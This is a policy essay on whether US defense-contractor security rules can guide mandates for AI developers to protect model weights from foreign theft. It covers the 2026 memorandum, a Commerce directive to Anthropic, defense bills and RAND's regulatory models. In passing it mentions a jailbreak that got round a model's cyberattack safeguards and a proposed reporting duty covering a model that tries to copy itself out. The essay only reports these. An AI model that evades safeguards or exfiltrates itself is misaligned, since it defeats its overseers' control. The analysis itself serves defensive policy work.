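Several leading developers already work for DoD. In 2025 it awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Mondaq reports. Google and xAI also supply a DoD platform for generative AI, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said DoD would "very soon" have the world's leading models on all its networks, including classified ones, according to Lawfare.

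A developer's model can run on a classified network even if the developer has no facility clearance, because a cleared cloud company could run a copy without the developer's staff seeing any secrets. The developer needs its own clearance, and a sponsor, if its staff must read classified information, for example to adapt the model for intelligence analysts. A list of DoD's AI suppliers is therefore a poor guide to which of them hold clearances.

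A clearance would do little for the weights of a developer's commercial models, which aren't classified, however valuable they are. DCSA would inspect the rooms and computers where the developer keeps government secrets, and it would have no reason to examine the cluster where the developer trains its next model. The protection that a model gets depends on where each copy is and what went into it:

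| Copy of the model | Protection under the defense rules |
|---|---|
| The commercial version on the developer's servers | None yet; section 1513 could cover it if DoD acquires the system |
| A copy on a classified network | The industrial security program's controls on that network |
| A copy retrained on classified reports | Probably the same controls, because the new weights could reveal what was in the reports |
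| A copy on a contractor's network that also holds CUI | The 110 requirements, because they apply to the whole system |
| The next model, still in training | None |

A foreign service that wanted a model's general abilities would have no reason to attack the classified network if the same weights were on a less protected commercial one. It would need the classified copy only to learn what the government had added. The developer could therefore meet every duty it owed under its clearance and still have the model's weights stolen.

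The developer's other obligations would be the same as any cleared company's. A large developer could confine most of them to one cleared unit, as a manufacturer with mostly civilian customers separates its defense division. That would keep the cost down but leave most of the researchers who know how the models work outside the program.

Duties imposed by a contract also end when the contract does. DoD labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March 2026, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). If DoD stops buying from a developer for such a reason, section 1513 will no longer cover that developer's models, even though a foreign state may want them as much as before.

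### The June 2026 memorandum

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, on the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. It replaced a memorandum President Biden signed in October 2024, as Crowell & Moring note. Most of NSPM-11 is about getting advanced models to soldiers and analysts quickly, but Section 4(c) is about protecting the models from theft.

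It gave DoD, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the country's most advanced AI. The agencies may offer:

- intelligence about threats
- joint exercises in which teams play the attacker
- help with vetting staff
- joint research on security that companies can't do alone
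- better physical and computer security for data centers
- technical support like that for defense contractors

The partnerships are also meant to counter malicious distillation, in which someone trains a model on a stronger model's answers. This copying requires no break-in, so safeguards for stored weights would not stop it.

Several of these offers would do things a company can't do for itself. For example, an employer can't search intelligence files for a job applicant's foreign contacts. If the joint exercises included attempts to steal model weights, they would test a developer's resistance more directly than any CMMC assessment tests a contractor's.

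The word "willing" means that section 4(c) imposes none of the four duties on companies. It directs agencies to offer help, which developers may decline. Few contractors use DoD's existing services, which is a discouraging precedent. But officials need to persuade only a handful of frontier developers, and these companies have the staff to act on a warning. The larger danger is that the developers that most need help will refuse it because they don't want officials looking at their security.

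Section 3(b) of the memorandum requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though agencies can grant waivers of up to a year. One of these policies is that no company may be able to switch off or alter an AI system that the military depends on without the government's approval. The termination requirement seems aimed mainly at developers that restrict how the military uses their models. An agency might also try to use it against a contractor with persistently poor security, because the same passage calls for measures to keep AI systems confidential.

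A separate task in Section 5(e) could lead to firmer requirements. It gave DoD, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence the same 120 days to write a joint strategy with baseline security practices for AI. The practices would apply to agencies that do national security work, which could pass them on to developers through contracts. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes the memorandum as an effort to speed up adoption while protecting the models from foreign theft and manipulation. Those aims can conflict, since a strict security condition could delay the use of a new model on a military network.

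### The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, a week after the memorandum, the government sent Anthropic a mandatory directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

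The directive applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. In response, the company turned off both models for every customer, presumably because it couldn't sort its users by citizenship in one evening. Its other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

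The government had not published the directive when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) analyzed it, so the fullest account of its contents comes from Anthropic, which objected to it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. It said the method had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

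If Anthropic's account is right, the order addressed misuse of the model by its users rather than theft. A foreign national who types questions into Fable 5 doesn't obtain its weights. Barring foreign users would not fix a jailbreak either, because the method works equally well for Americans, and a foreign intelligence service could use an American's account. The government may have had other evidence that it didn't share with the company, but outsiders can't tell without the letter.

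The industrial security program also restricts foreign citizens, but in a much more selective way:

| | Industrial security program | June 2026 directive, as Anthropic described it |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Classified information | All use of two commercial models |
| Foreign citizens | Limited access for people with rare skills, case by case | No access |
| US citizens | Access only after vetting and only if their job requires it | No restriction |
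| When the company learns the rule | Before it receives any secrets | On the day it must comply |
| Text of the rule | Public regulation | Unpublished letter |

The program is stricter than the directive toward US citizens, because citizenship alone doesn't entitle anyone to see a secret. A rule based only on nationality would not have affected Chi Mak, a naturalized US citizen who collected submarine research for China. The program is more lenient toward foreign citizens, at least on paper, because officials can consider them individually. It also gives a company time to organize its work, whereas the directive immediately cut off Anthropic's foreign researchers from the company's newest models. Critics of defense-style rules for AI fear this kind of disruption more than the cost of assessments.

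The directive came closest to an outcome duty, because Anthropic had to make sure that no foreign national had access and, by its account, the government didn't prescribe how. The company chose the only method certain to work, which also cut off every American customer. A developer under an outcome duty to protect its weights would have a similar reason to be overcautious, and might keep a useful model off the market because it couldn't be sure of securing it. The directive applied only to Anthropic and didn't depend on a DoD contract.

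Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access. In November 2026 it released successors to both models, according to its announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, so the order did not stop the company from developing and releasing this line of models. But it showed that the government is prepared to use export controls, on a few hours' notice, to decide who may use a commercial model.

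### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

Congress has been considering further measures in its next defense authorization act. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In early December, Congress was still debating the bill and weighing stricter controls on AI chips, according to the Washington Sun. The provisions below are therefore proposals that negotiators could change or drop.

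The Senate committee's version, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), includes a section titled "Insider threat reporting and voluntary guidance for large artificial intelligence contractors". That section would address a weakness of section 1513, which mentions insiders only in DoD's workforce. The bill also has sections on prototypes of secure AI data centers, security standards for the AI agents that DoD uses, and grants to help small businesses pay for CMMC assessments. The prototypes could help developers reach SL5.

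In the House, Representative Ronny Jackson of Texas offered a similar amendment on insider threats. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would give DoD 180 days to issue voluntary guidance that helps AI contractors reduce the risk of espionage by their staff. Voluntary guidance creates no duty, but it could matter after a theft, because a company that had ignored clear official advice would find it harder to argue that its security was adequate.

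A House subcommittee proposed a reporting program in May 2026, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. DoD would collect reports of AI systems that cause harm, operate outside their approved limits or have exploitable weaknesses. DoD could not penalize contractors merely for reporting in good faith, much as DFARS 204.7302 protects companies that report a cyber incident. But the program defines an incident by what an AI system does. If a foreign service quietly copied a model's weights, the theft itself would not count because the system would keep working normally.

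Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would close that gap. She introduced the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) on June 2, 2026, separately from the defense bill. It would put a reporting clause into DoD's contracts with companies that supply frontier models, including contracts they have already signed. DoD would decide which models count. A company would have 72 hours from discovery to report:

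- theft of model weights or unauthorized access to them, including by a model that tries to copy itself out
- credible evidence that someone has attempted such a theft
- attempts by a foreign adversary to obtain sensitive information about a model, including through insiders or people who hide their affiliations
- a compromised supplier, or tampering with training data

Developers would have seven days to report newly discovered vulnerabilities and worrying behavior by a model. DoD would send the reports to the NSA and US Cyber Command, among others, and notify Congress within a week.

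The proposed clause combines the 72-hour deadline of clause 7012 with something like the industrial security program's wider view of espionage. An AI developer would have to report that a stranger had offered an engineer money if the stranger was acting for a foreign adversary. The duty would also cover any model the contractor develops, whether or not DoD uses it, including the next model in training, which section 1513 leaves out.

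The bill's reporting section would not require better protection of the weights, and it has no equivalent of the rule that a report alone doesn't prove a breach. A developer might worry that it would lose the contract if it reported honestly, although staying silent would break the clause. Like section 1513, the bill would apply only to companies that supply DoD. A developer that sold nothing to DoD could lose its best model's weights to a foreign state without breaking either rule or having to tell DoD.

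## Does the precedent carry over to AI developers?

The United States makes private companies guard defense secrets against foreign spies. Some people argue that it can and should therefore make AI developers guard their models in the same way. An argument from precedent works only if the two cases are alike in the respects that matter, and this one rests on six premises:

1. A theft harms the country more than it harms the company, for AI developers as for defense contractors.
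2. The government has a comparable way to make AI developers comply.
3. A written list of safeguards can stop a state.
4. Someone outside the company can check whether it complies.
5. The government will do its share by vetting staff, passing on intelligence and testing defenses.
6. The cost won't hand the lead in AI to foreign rivals.

The evidence is strongest for the premise about checking compliance. The premise that a list of safeguards can stop a state is false as stated, though a weaker version holds. Whether the other four premises hold depends on which models a rule covers and on what Congress and the security agencies do.

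### Whose secret, and whose loss

DoD can tell a radar maker how to store its antenna drawings because the drawings are government information. A commercial model's weights belong to its developer, which may publish them. RAND (2024) notes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the public can download it. A duty to protect weights from foreign spies would make little sense for a developer that was free to publish them.

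But the government also makes the owners of reactors and chemical plants secure their own property to protect people nearby. Nuclear regulation is therefore the better precedent for why the government might impose a duty on AI developers, while the defense rules are more useful for deciding what that duty should require.

The harm from a stolen model is harder to establish than the harm from a damaged reactor. Mitch and colleagues note that little precedent shows how a private company's security failure in AI could seriously damage society, so policy may depend on how officials perceive the risk. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that the main danger is the theft of models that developers use internally but haven't released, which China could use for military purposes, for hacking or to build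 its own next generation of models. The article adds that the Chinese military already uses American models that anyone can download. If so, a stolen model gives China only the abilities that those models lack.

The case for applying the precedent is strongest for an unreleased model that is well ahead of any public model and has dangerous abilities, such as finding software flaws or automating AI research. If a stolen model is no better than one a foreign service could download, the loss falls mostly on the developer, which already has a commercial reason to prevent the theft.

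### A customer's leverage

DoD has power over contractors mainly because it buys from them, and a frontier developer could probably do without its business. DoD's 2025 AI contracts were worth up to $200 million each, or at most 2 percent of the revenue of a developer that takes in $10 billion a year.

Selling to the government doesn't necessarily bring a developer's laboratory under the rules either. Federal agencies can use several frontier models through government-approved cloud services. According to Mitch and colleagues, this lets developers serve agencies without applying the full set of security controls to the systems they build the models on. Section 1513 could narrow this gap, but only for AI that DoD acquires.

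Tightening a rule that applies only through government contracts also weakens it, because each new requirement gives more developers a reason to stop selling to the government. A law that applied to every developer of powerful models wouldn't have this problem.

The government has some power over developers without a new law. The Commerce Department's June 2026 directive bound Anthropic without relying on a contract. However, it restricted who could use two models and didn't tell the company how to protect the models' weights. The Cipher Brief mentions earlier proposals for export rules that would have required companies to secure models they stored or trained abroad. These powers are a poor basis for a lasting security program because they concern transfers to foreigners, while most of the work to protect weights happens inside the United States.

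The defense precedent shows that companies will accept heavy duties in return for business they want. It is much weaker evidence that the government can impose those duties, without an act of Congress, on companies that don't need the business.

### Can a list of safeguards stop a state?

The defense rules' main protection against state hackers is NIST SP 800-172. NIST replaced the 2021 version in May 2026, adding 80 requirements and withdrawing 12, according to the law firm Wiley's *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026). Much of the new material is about suppliers. CMMC Level 3, which DoD has suspended, still relies on 24 requirements from the 2021 version.

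Pillitteri and Ross (2026) don't expect agencies to select every requirement in *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information*. Each agency chooses based on its mission and risk assessments. A company that meets the selected requirements has complied with its contract, but nobody has shown that meeting them would stop a particular attacker.

RAND worked in the other direction. It described the attacker first, then asked more than 30 experts what it would take to keep that attacker away from model weights. The results are much more demanding:

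| | CMMC Level 3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Isolate sensitive systems from the rest of the network | Isolate stored weights and use hardware to limit how fast data can leave | Keep weights on a completely isolated network, except copies in production use |
| Insiders | Protect systems if damaging information emerges about someone with access | Run an advanced insider threat program and occasionally test employees' integrity | Supervise everyone's access |
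| Suppliers | Have a plan for supplier risks | Audit the source code of the hardware in all devices | Use only in-house products or extremely reliable suppliers |
| Testing | Hire experts to attempt a break-in every year | Have a team try to steal the weights | Also search for flaws that nobody else has found |

SL4 also calls for four independent layers of security and SL5 for eight, because a state may know of many software flaws that the defenders don't. A developer that met every Level 3 requirement would still fall well short of SL4.

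One difficulty is that NIST wrote its lists for ordinary computer networks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examined how well common standards, including SP 800-171, fit data centers that train frontier models. Ordinary defenses inspect traffic as it enters or leaves a network, but most traffic in a training cluster moves between the chips, at volumes that inspection tools may not be able to handle. Developers also save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, during training so that they can recover from a failure. These copies are portable, and the standards do too little to protect them. The think tank found most existing controls sound but recommended adding AI-specific ones.

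Mitch and colleagues found similar gaps when they compared 126 measures from SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of standards. For example, no detailed standard covered a developer's automated attempts to steal its own weights or the vetting of its investors.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is meant to fill some of these gaps. The nonprofit SL5 Task Force published the draft in March 2026 after consulting former government officials and security staff from frontier developers. The standard places model weights in "enclaves" inside a network with no outside connections. Only tested, digitally signed code can run there. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, even if every other defense fails. If a model's weights took up two terabytes and the limit were one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy them, giving defenders time to notice.

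The draft also acknowledges large gaps. It covers only measures that take years to prepare. Current AI chips don't provide all the protection it requires, and nobody can reliably detect training data that a skilled attacker has poisoned. The draft's limits on moving data might prevent a developer from training one model across several distant sites.

Experts disagree about whether any list of security measures would be enough. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought its SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states' top-priority operations.

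The intrusion record supports the weaker version of the premise, that good safeguards can defeat many of a state's routine operations and make the rest slower and more expensive. Russian hackers were still getting into cleared companies by guessing passwords, which good safeguards can prevent. A list of safeguards will be more useful if the government treats it as a minimum and also sends skilled teams to try to steal the model weights, since a successful test theft would show what the list had missed.

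### Checking a handful of developers

CMMC's outside assessments had problems partly because the program had one authorized assessment firm for every 700 or so companies that would need a certificate. Mitch and colleagues expect that, because only a few companies train frontier models, oversight could involve more direct contact and be designed for each developer.

The number of organizations a rule covers affects how closely the government can oversee them. US health privacy rules cover more than a million care providers, insurers and related entities, and at one point the government had only 60 investigators to enforce them. If 60 inspectors oversaw six AI developers, there would be ten for each company.

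Inspections would pose some difficulties even though there are few AI developers. Inspectors would need to understand both AI training clusters and the methods of foreign intelligence services, and the developers would compete to hire the same people. Inspectors would also have to examine the developers' suppliers, such as chip makers and data center operators.

Who checks a developer's security would also matter. Under the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a developer's own security chief or site security manager approves its most secure rooms, whereas the government does this for classified work. A developer eager to start a training run could press that person to approve a room before it was ready. The defense contractors' false scores show that companies may misreport their security when nobody outside checks it.

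Break-in tests would give better evidence than an inspector's checklist if they lasted long enough. Mitch and colleagues found that commercial testers typically spend two or three months on a client, while a government team imitating a state attacker spent about eight months on one civilian agency's network. Such long tests would be easier to require for AI than for defense, because officials could run one on each frontier developer but not on tens of thousands of defense contractors.

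### The government's side of the bargain

A cleared company can rely on the government to vet its engineers, but an AI developer with no classified work can't ask for this service. Mitch and colleagues describe three ways to extend it:

- **Full clearances.** Officials could investigate researchers in sensitive jobs even if no federal contract requires it, then keep monitoring them. Only US citizens would qualify.
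- **Background checks without a clearance.** Officials could look for ties to foreign intelligence agencies and leave the hiring decision to the company. This could include foreign citizens, but the government would need new legal authority.
- **Database screening.** The company could submit names and receive a pass or fail. A similar program for chemical plants identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism.

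All three have limits. DCSA already had a large backlog of investigations in 2025. A database can flag an innocent person because of an outdated record, and it can't identify an employee with no suspicious history who would sell a secret. Even full vetting failed to stop Chi Mak.

Companies could do more vetting themselves. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets out five levels of trust, with interviews of employees and their references at the top two. Only people at the highest level could enter the most secure rooms unescorted, and two authorized people would have to be present at all times. But the standard leaves open whether private vetting can ever be good enough against a state.

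Government intelligence sharing has been another weak point. Interviewees told Mitch and colleagues that warnings were sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that companies had to deal with a confusing number of agencies. One said that officials shared too much technical data that companies could get elsewhere and too little analysis to help executives decide how much to invest. Warnings could be more useful if officials first asked developers what they needed to know.

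Some government break-in teams can use classified knowledge of how Chinese and Russian services work, which gives them an advantage over commercial teams. But government teams are short of staff, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lost some of its team members in early 2025. Developers also may not want officials inside their networks. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with joint exercises in which the government team shows the company's defenders what it is doing as it attacks.

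The June 2026 memorandum promised willing developers this kind of help, but the government's record with defense contractors suggests officials may not provide enough. If Congress imposes a duty, it should specify what the government owes developers in return. A developer that asked officials to vet an engineer and waited a year for an answer should bear less blame for that engineer's theft than one that never asked.

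### Delay and the foreign competition

Assessment fees would hardly matter to a frontier developer, but slower research might. How much delay the United States can accept depends partly on how far ahead its developers are. A Cipher Brief article published before the White House's July 2025 AI plan cited estimates that Chinese AI was 7 to 10 months behind. The gap may have narrowed since.

Suppose a US developer is three months ahead of its Chinese rivals, and security restrictions slow its research by 5 percent while the rivals keep up their pace. The developer would lose about 18 days a year, so its lead would last five years. If the restrictions slowed research by 30 percent, the lead would be gone in ten months. Theft of a model could wipe out the developer's lead in that model almost at once, if the thief had enough computing power to run it.

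The premise therefore depends on keeping the delay small. RAND suggests letting researchers run and study a model through a restricted interface that makes its weights hard to copy. Some of the experts insisted that only a few dozen people should have access to the weights themselves, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable.

To limit the delay another way, the SL5 Task Force would have developers start now on the buildings and hardware that take years to prepare, so that they could reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. They could then postpone the most disruptive restrictions until a model was dangerous enough to justify them. But a developer might decide too late, after a foreign service had already copied the model.

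Neither idea does much to protect research methods. A rule that protected model weights closely and research ideas more lightly would probably reduce the United States' lead only a little, while treating both as military secrets might reduce it far more.

### RAND's four models for AI

A government that accepted most of the argument would still have to decide who sets the rules and who must follow them. Mitch and colleagues studied existing US security regimes to help answer these questions. They refer to seven regimes but list eight case studies: the rules for chemical plants, the electric grid, nuclear power, classified contracts, unclassified defense information, cloud services for federal agencies, health records and payment cards. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. Few were current employees of AI developers,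 and some federal officials were reluctant to take part during the change of administration.

The study identifies four elements of a working regime: a capable body in charge, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. Regimes with a weak element tended to leave more gaps in security. Health privacy regulators, for example, at first relied on companies' self-assessments, and found widespread violations when they began auditing. Most regimes used punishment sparingly and gave companies a chance to fix problems first.

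The researchers then designed three regimes for AI and added a fourth option without binding rules. They rated each on how much security it would provide, how likely developers were to comply, and how well it would limit the burden on industry.

| Model | Who must follow it | Security | Compliance | Limiting the burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards set by law | All developers of high-risk models | High | High | Low |
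| Authorization for federal use | Developers that serve federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Developers that choose to join | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low | High |

These ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements of results. Authorization for federal use comes closest to CMMC, since it relies on the government's power as a customer. Oddly, it would require developers whose models handle Secret or Top Secret data to meet the equivalent of SL5, which RAND had judged impossible a year earlier. The legislated model is closer to nuclear regulation than to the defense rules.

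Under the legislated model, Congress would give a new institute in the Commerce Department power over developers. The institute would sort them by how much computation they used to train a model:

| Tier | Training computation (number of operations) | Security requirements | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 10²⁶ | Basic safeguards, plus goals for resisting states | Regular audits, government break-in tests and continuous reporting |
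| 2 | 10²³ to 10²⁶ | Basic safeguards | Yearly audits |
| 3 | Less than 10²³ | Registration and basic safeguards | Self-certification |

Developers in the top two tiers would write a security plan covering their staff, buildings and suppliers. Inspectors would visit sites, interview employees and compare the plan with what they found. All covered developers would have to report a serious incident within 72 hours of discovering it and submit a risk report every quarter. Employees could report violations confidentially.

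A developer that failed an audit would first get a deadline to fix the problem, such as 30 days for a critical weakness or 90 for a moderate one. If it missed the deadline, fines could run from $100,000 for late paperwork to $10 million or more for willful negligence, with perhaps $5 million for each further day. The researchers suggest capping the total at a share of revenue, such as 2 percent. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the cap would be $200 million, which a $10 million fine plus the daily fines would reach in 38 days. That cap is small compared with the billions in harm a stolen model might do. The institute could also halt training or sales, which a developer racing its competitors would probably fear much more.

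Sorting developers by computation is simple, but a fixed threshold would go out of date. If better methods keep halving the computation needed every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about an eighth as many in two years. An equally capable model would then fall into the middle tier and no longer be subject to the tests against state attackers.

Even the top tier would aim only for SL3 and SL4, so the strictest of the four models would leave defense against the most determined state operations largely to the government. The institute would judge a developer mainly by its plan, safeguards and test results, although one of the model's sample goals, preventing sophisticated state attackers from accessing the weights, sounds like an outcome duty.

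### Three positions on who should do the work

Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argues for defense-grade duties. Arnold, a political scientist who has written about the harms of government secrecy, thinks that developers of the most dangerous models have more in common with private nuclear facilities than with ordinary technology companies. Under Arnold's proposal, these developers would use government-audited data centers, their staff would hold clearances, and officials would treat the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. Less risky models would face lighter rules or none, and the government would help pay for the security.

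Making weights a state secret would remove the objection that they belong to the developer, because the government could then control them as it controls the radar's wartime frequencies. But a company couldn't easily sell a secret model to the public, so the proposal is more practical for models that stay inside the laboratory. Secrecy would also keep many foreign researchers away from the most important work, and Arnold doesn't estimate how much that would slow the United States down.

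Others want the government itself to do more. The Cipher Brief's article argues that companies lack the tools and legal powers to counter a state. It proposes that intelligence agencies look for plots against AI developers and warn them quickly, that security agencies write voluntary guidelines, and that one agency take the lead. Nevo also proposes a national effort to reach SL5. Government help is essential at the highest security levels, but if it remains voluntary, a developer that prefers speed to security can decline it.

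Opponents of mandates reply that developers already have strong reasons to protect their models. Mitch and colleagues add that officials may know too little about AI to write good rules, and that detailed rules can lead companies to treat security as a compliance exercise. They think an industry body might find cheaper and more effective measures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a compromise that would require developers to publish their safety evaluations and plans for reducing risks. Arnold objects that publishing such plans doesn't keep spies out.

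The opponents have a good case against long lists of detailed requirements, which could lock developers into today's methods in a field that changes every few months. Their case against outside testing is weaker, because testing leaves a developer free to choose its own defenses and shows whether they work. The government needs to take part in the testing, because commercial teams don't have classified knowledge of foreign services' methods.

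### Weights stolen from a cloud supplier

Suppose a developer protects its own offices and networks well but rents chips from a cloud supplier and keeps a copy of its best model there. A foreign intelligence service breaks into the network the supplier uses to manage its machines and copies the model's weights. The table shows roughly who would be responsible for what if Congress modeled an AI rule on each of the regimes in the study.

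| Pattern for the rule | The developer's responsibility | The cloud supplier's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial security program | Run its own security program, and report the supplier if it learns that the supplier can't protect the weights | Run its own security program or risk losing its clearance |
| Clause 7012 | Choose a supplier with adequate security, and report the theft within 72 hours of discovering it | Do what it promised the developer by contract |
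| Federal cloud authorization | Little, because the supplier holds the authorization | Maintain the required safeguards or lose the authorization |
| Nuclear power | Be able to stop the attackers the rule describes, if the developer holds the license | The same, if the supplier holds the license |
| Chemical plants | Little, unless its own sites are also high-risk | Follow the security plan that officials approved for the data center |
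| Electric grid | Meet the industry's shared standards | Meet the same standards |
| Health records | Maintain its own safeguards, with the breach made public | Maintain safeguards for the data it handles for others |
| Payment cards | Meet the industry's standard | Meet the same standard |

The nuclear pattern is the only one in which responsibility for a successful attack depends directly on the attackers' strength. If the foreign service used methods that the license holder had to expect under the rule, the license holder should have stopped the attack. If only a military could have carried out the attack, the public would bear the loss.

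A rule modeled on clause 7012 would leave a gap, because the supplier would have no contract with the government. Officials could take action against the developer for choosing a bad supplier, but they would have to rely on the developer to hold the supplier to its promises. But a frontier developer has more bargaining power than a machine shop, since it may be one of the supplier's largest customers, and it could insist on inspections and immediate notice of any break-in.

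Early notice would be vital because the evidence would be on the supplier's machines. If the supplier noticed the intruder in March but didn't tell the developer until June, the developer could report the theft in June and still meet a 72-hour deadline. RAND's legislated model would allow the same delay unless it also covers suppliers. Each company should have its own deadline, and the supplier should report to both the government and the developer.

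The developer could also depend less on the supplier by using confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted until they are inside a protected part of the chip, so that even someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read them. But the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* lists gaps in current chips, including that some rely on another processor for part of this protection. Manufacturers also generally don't promise to stop an attacker who can physically tamper with the hardware.

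A sensible rule would divide responsibility according to what each party controlled. The supplier should be responsible if a foreign intelligence service used an old flaw that the supplier had failed to fix, and the developer should be responsible if the service logged in with a developer's stolen password because the developer hadn't required multi-factor authentication. If the service altered the chips before the supplier bought them, in an operation that took years and that neither company could realistically have detected, Congress would do better to accept in advance that the public bears the loss than to fine a company.
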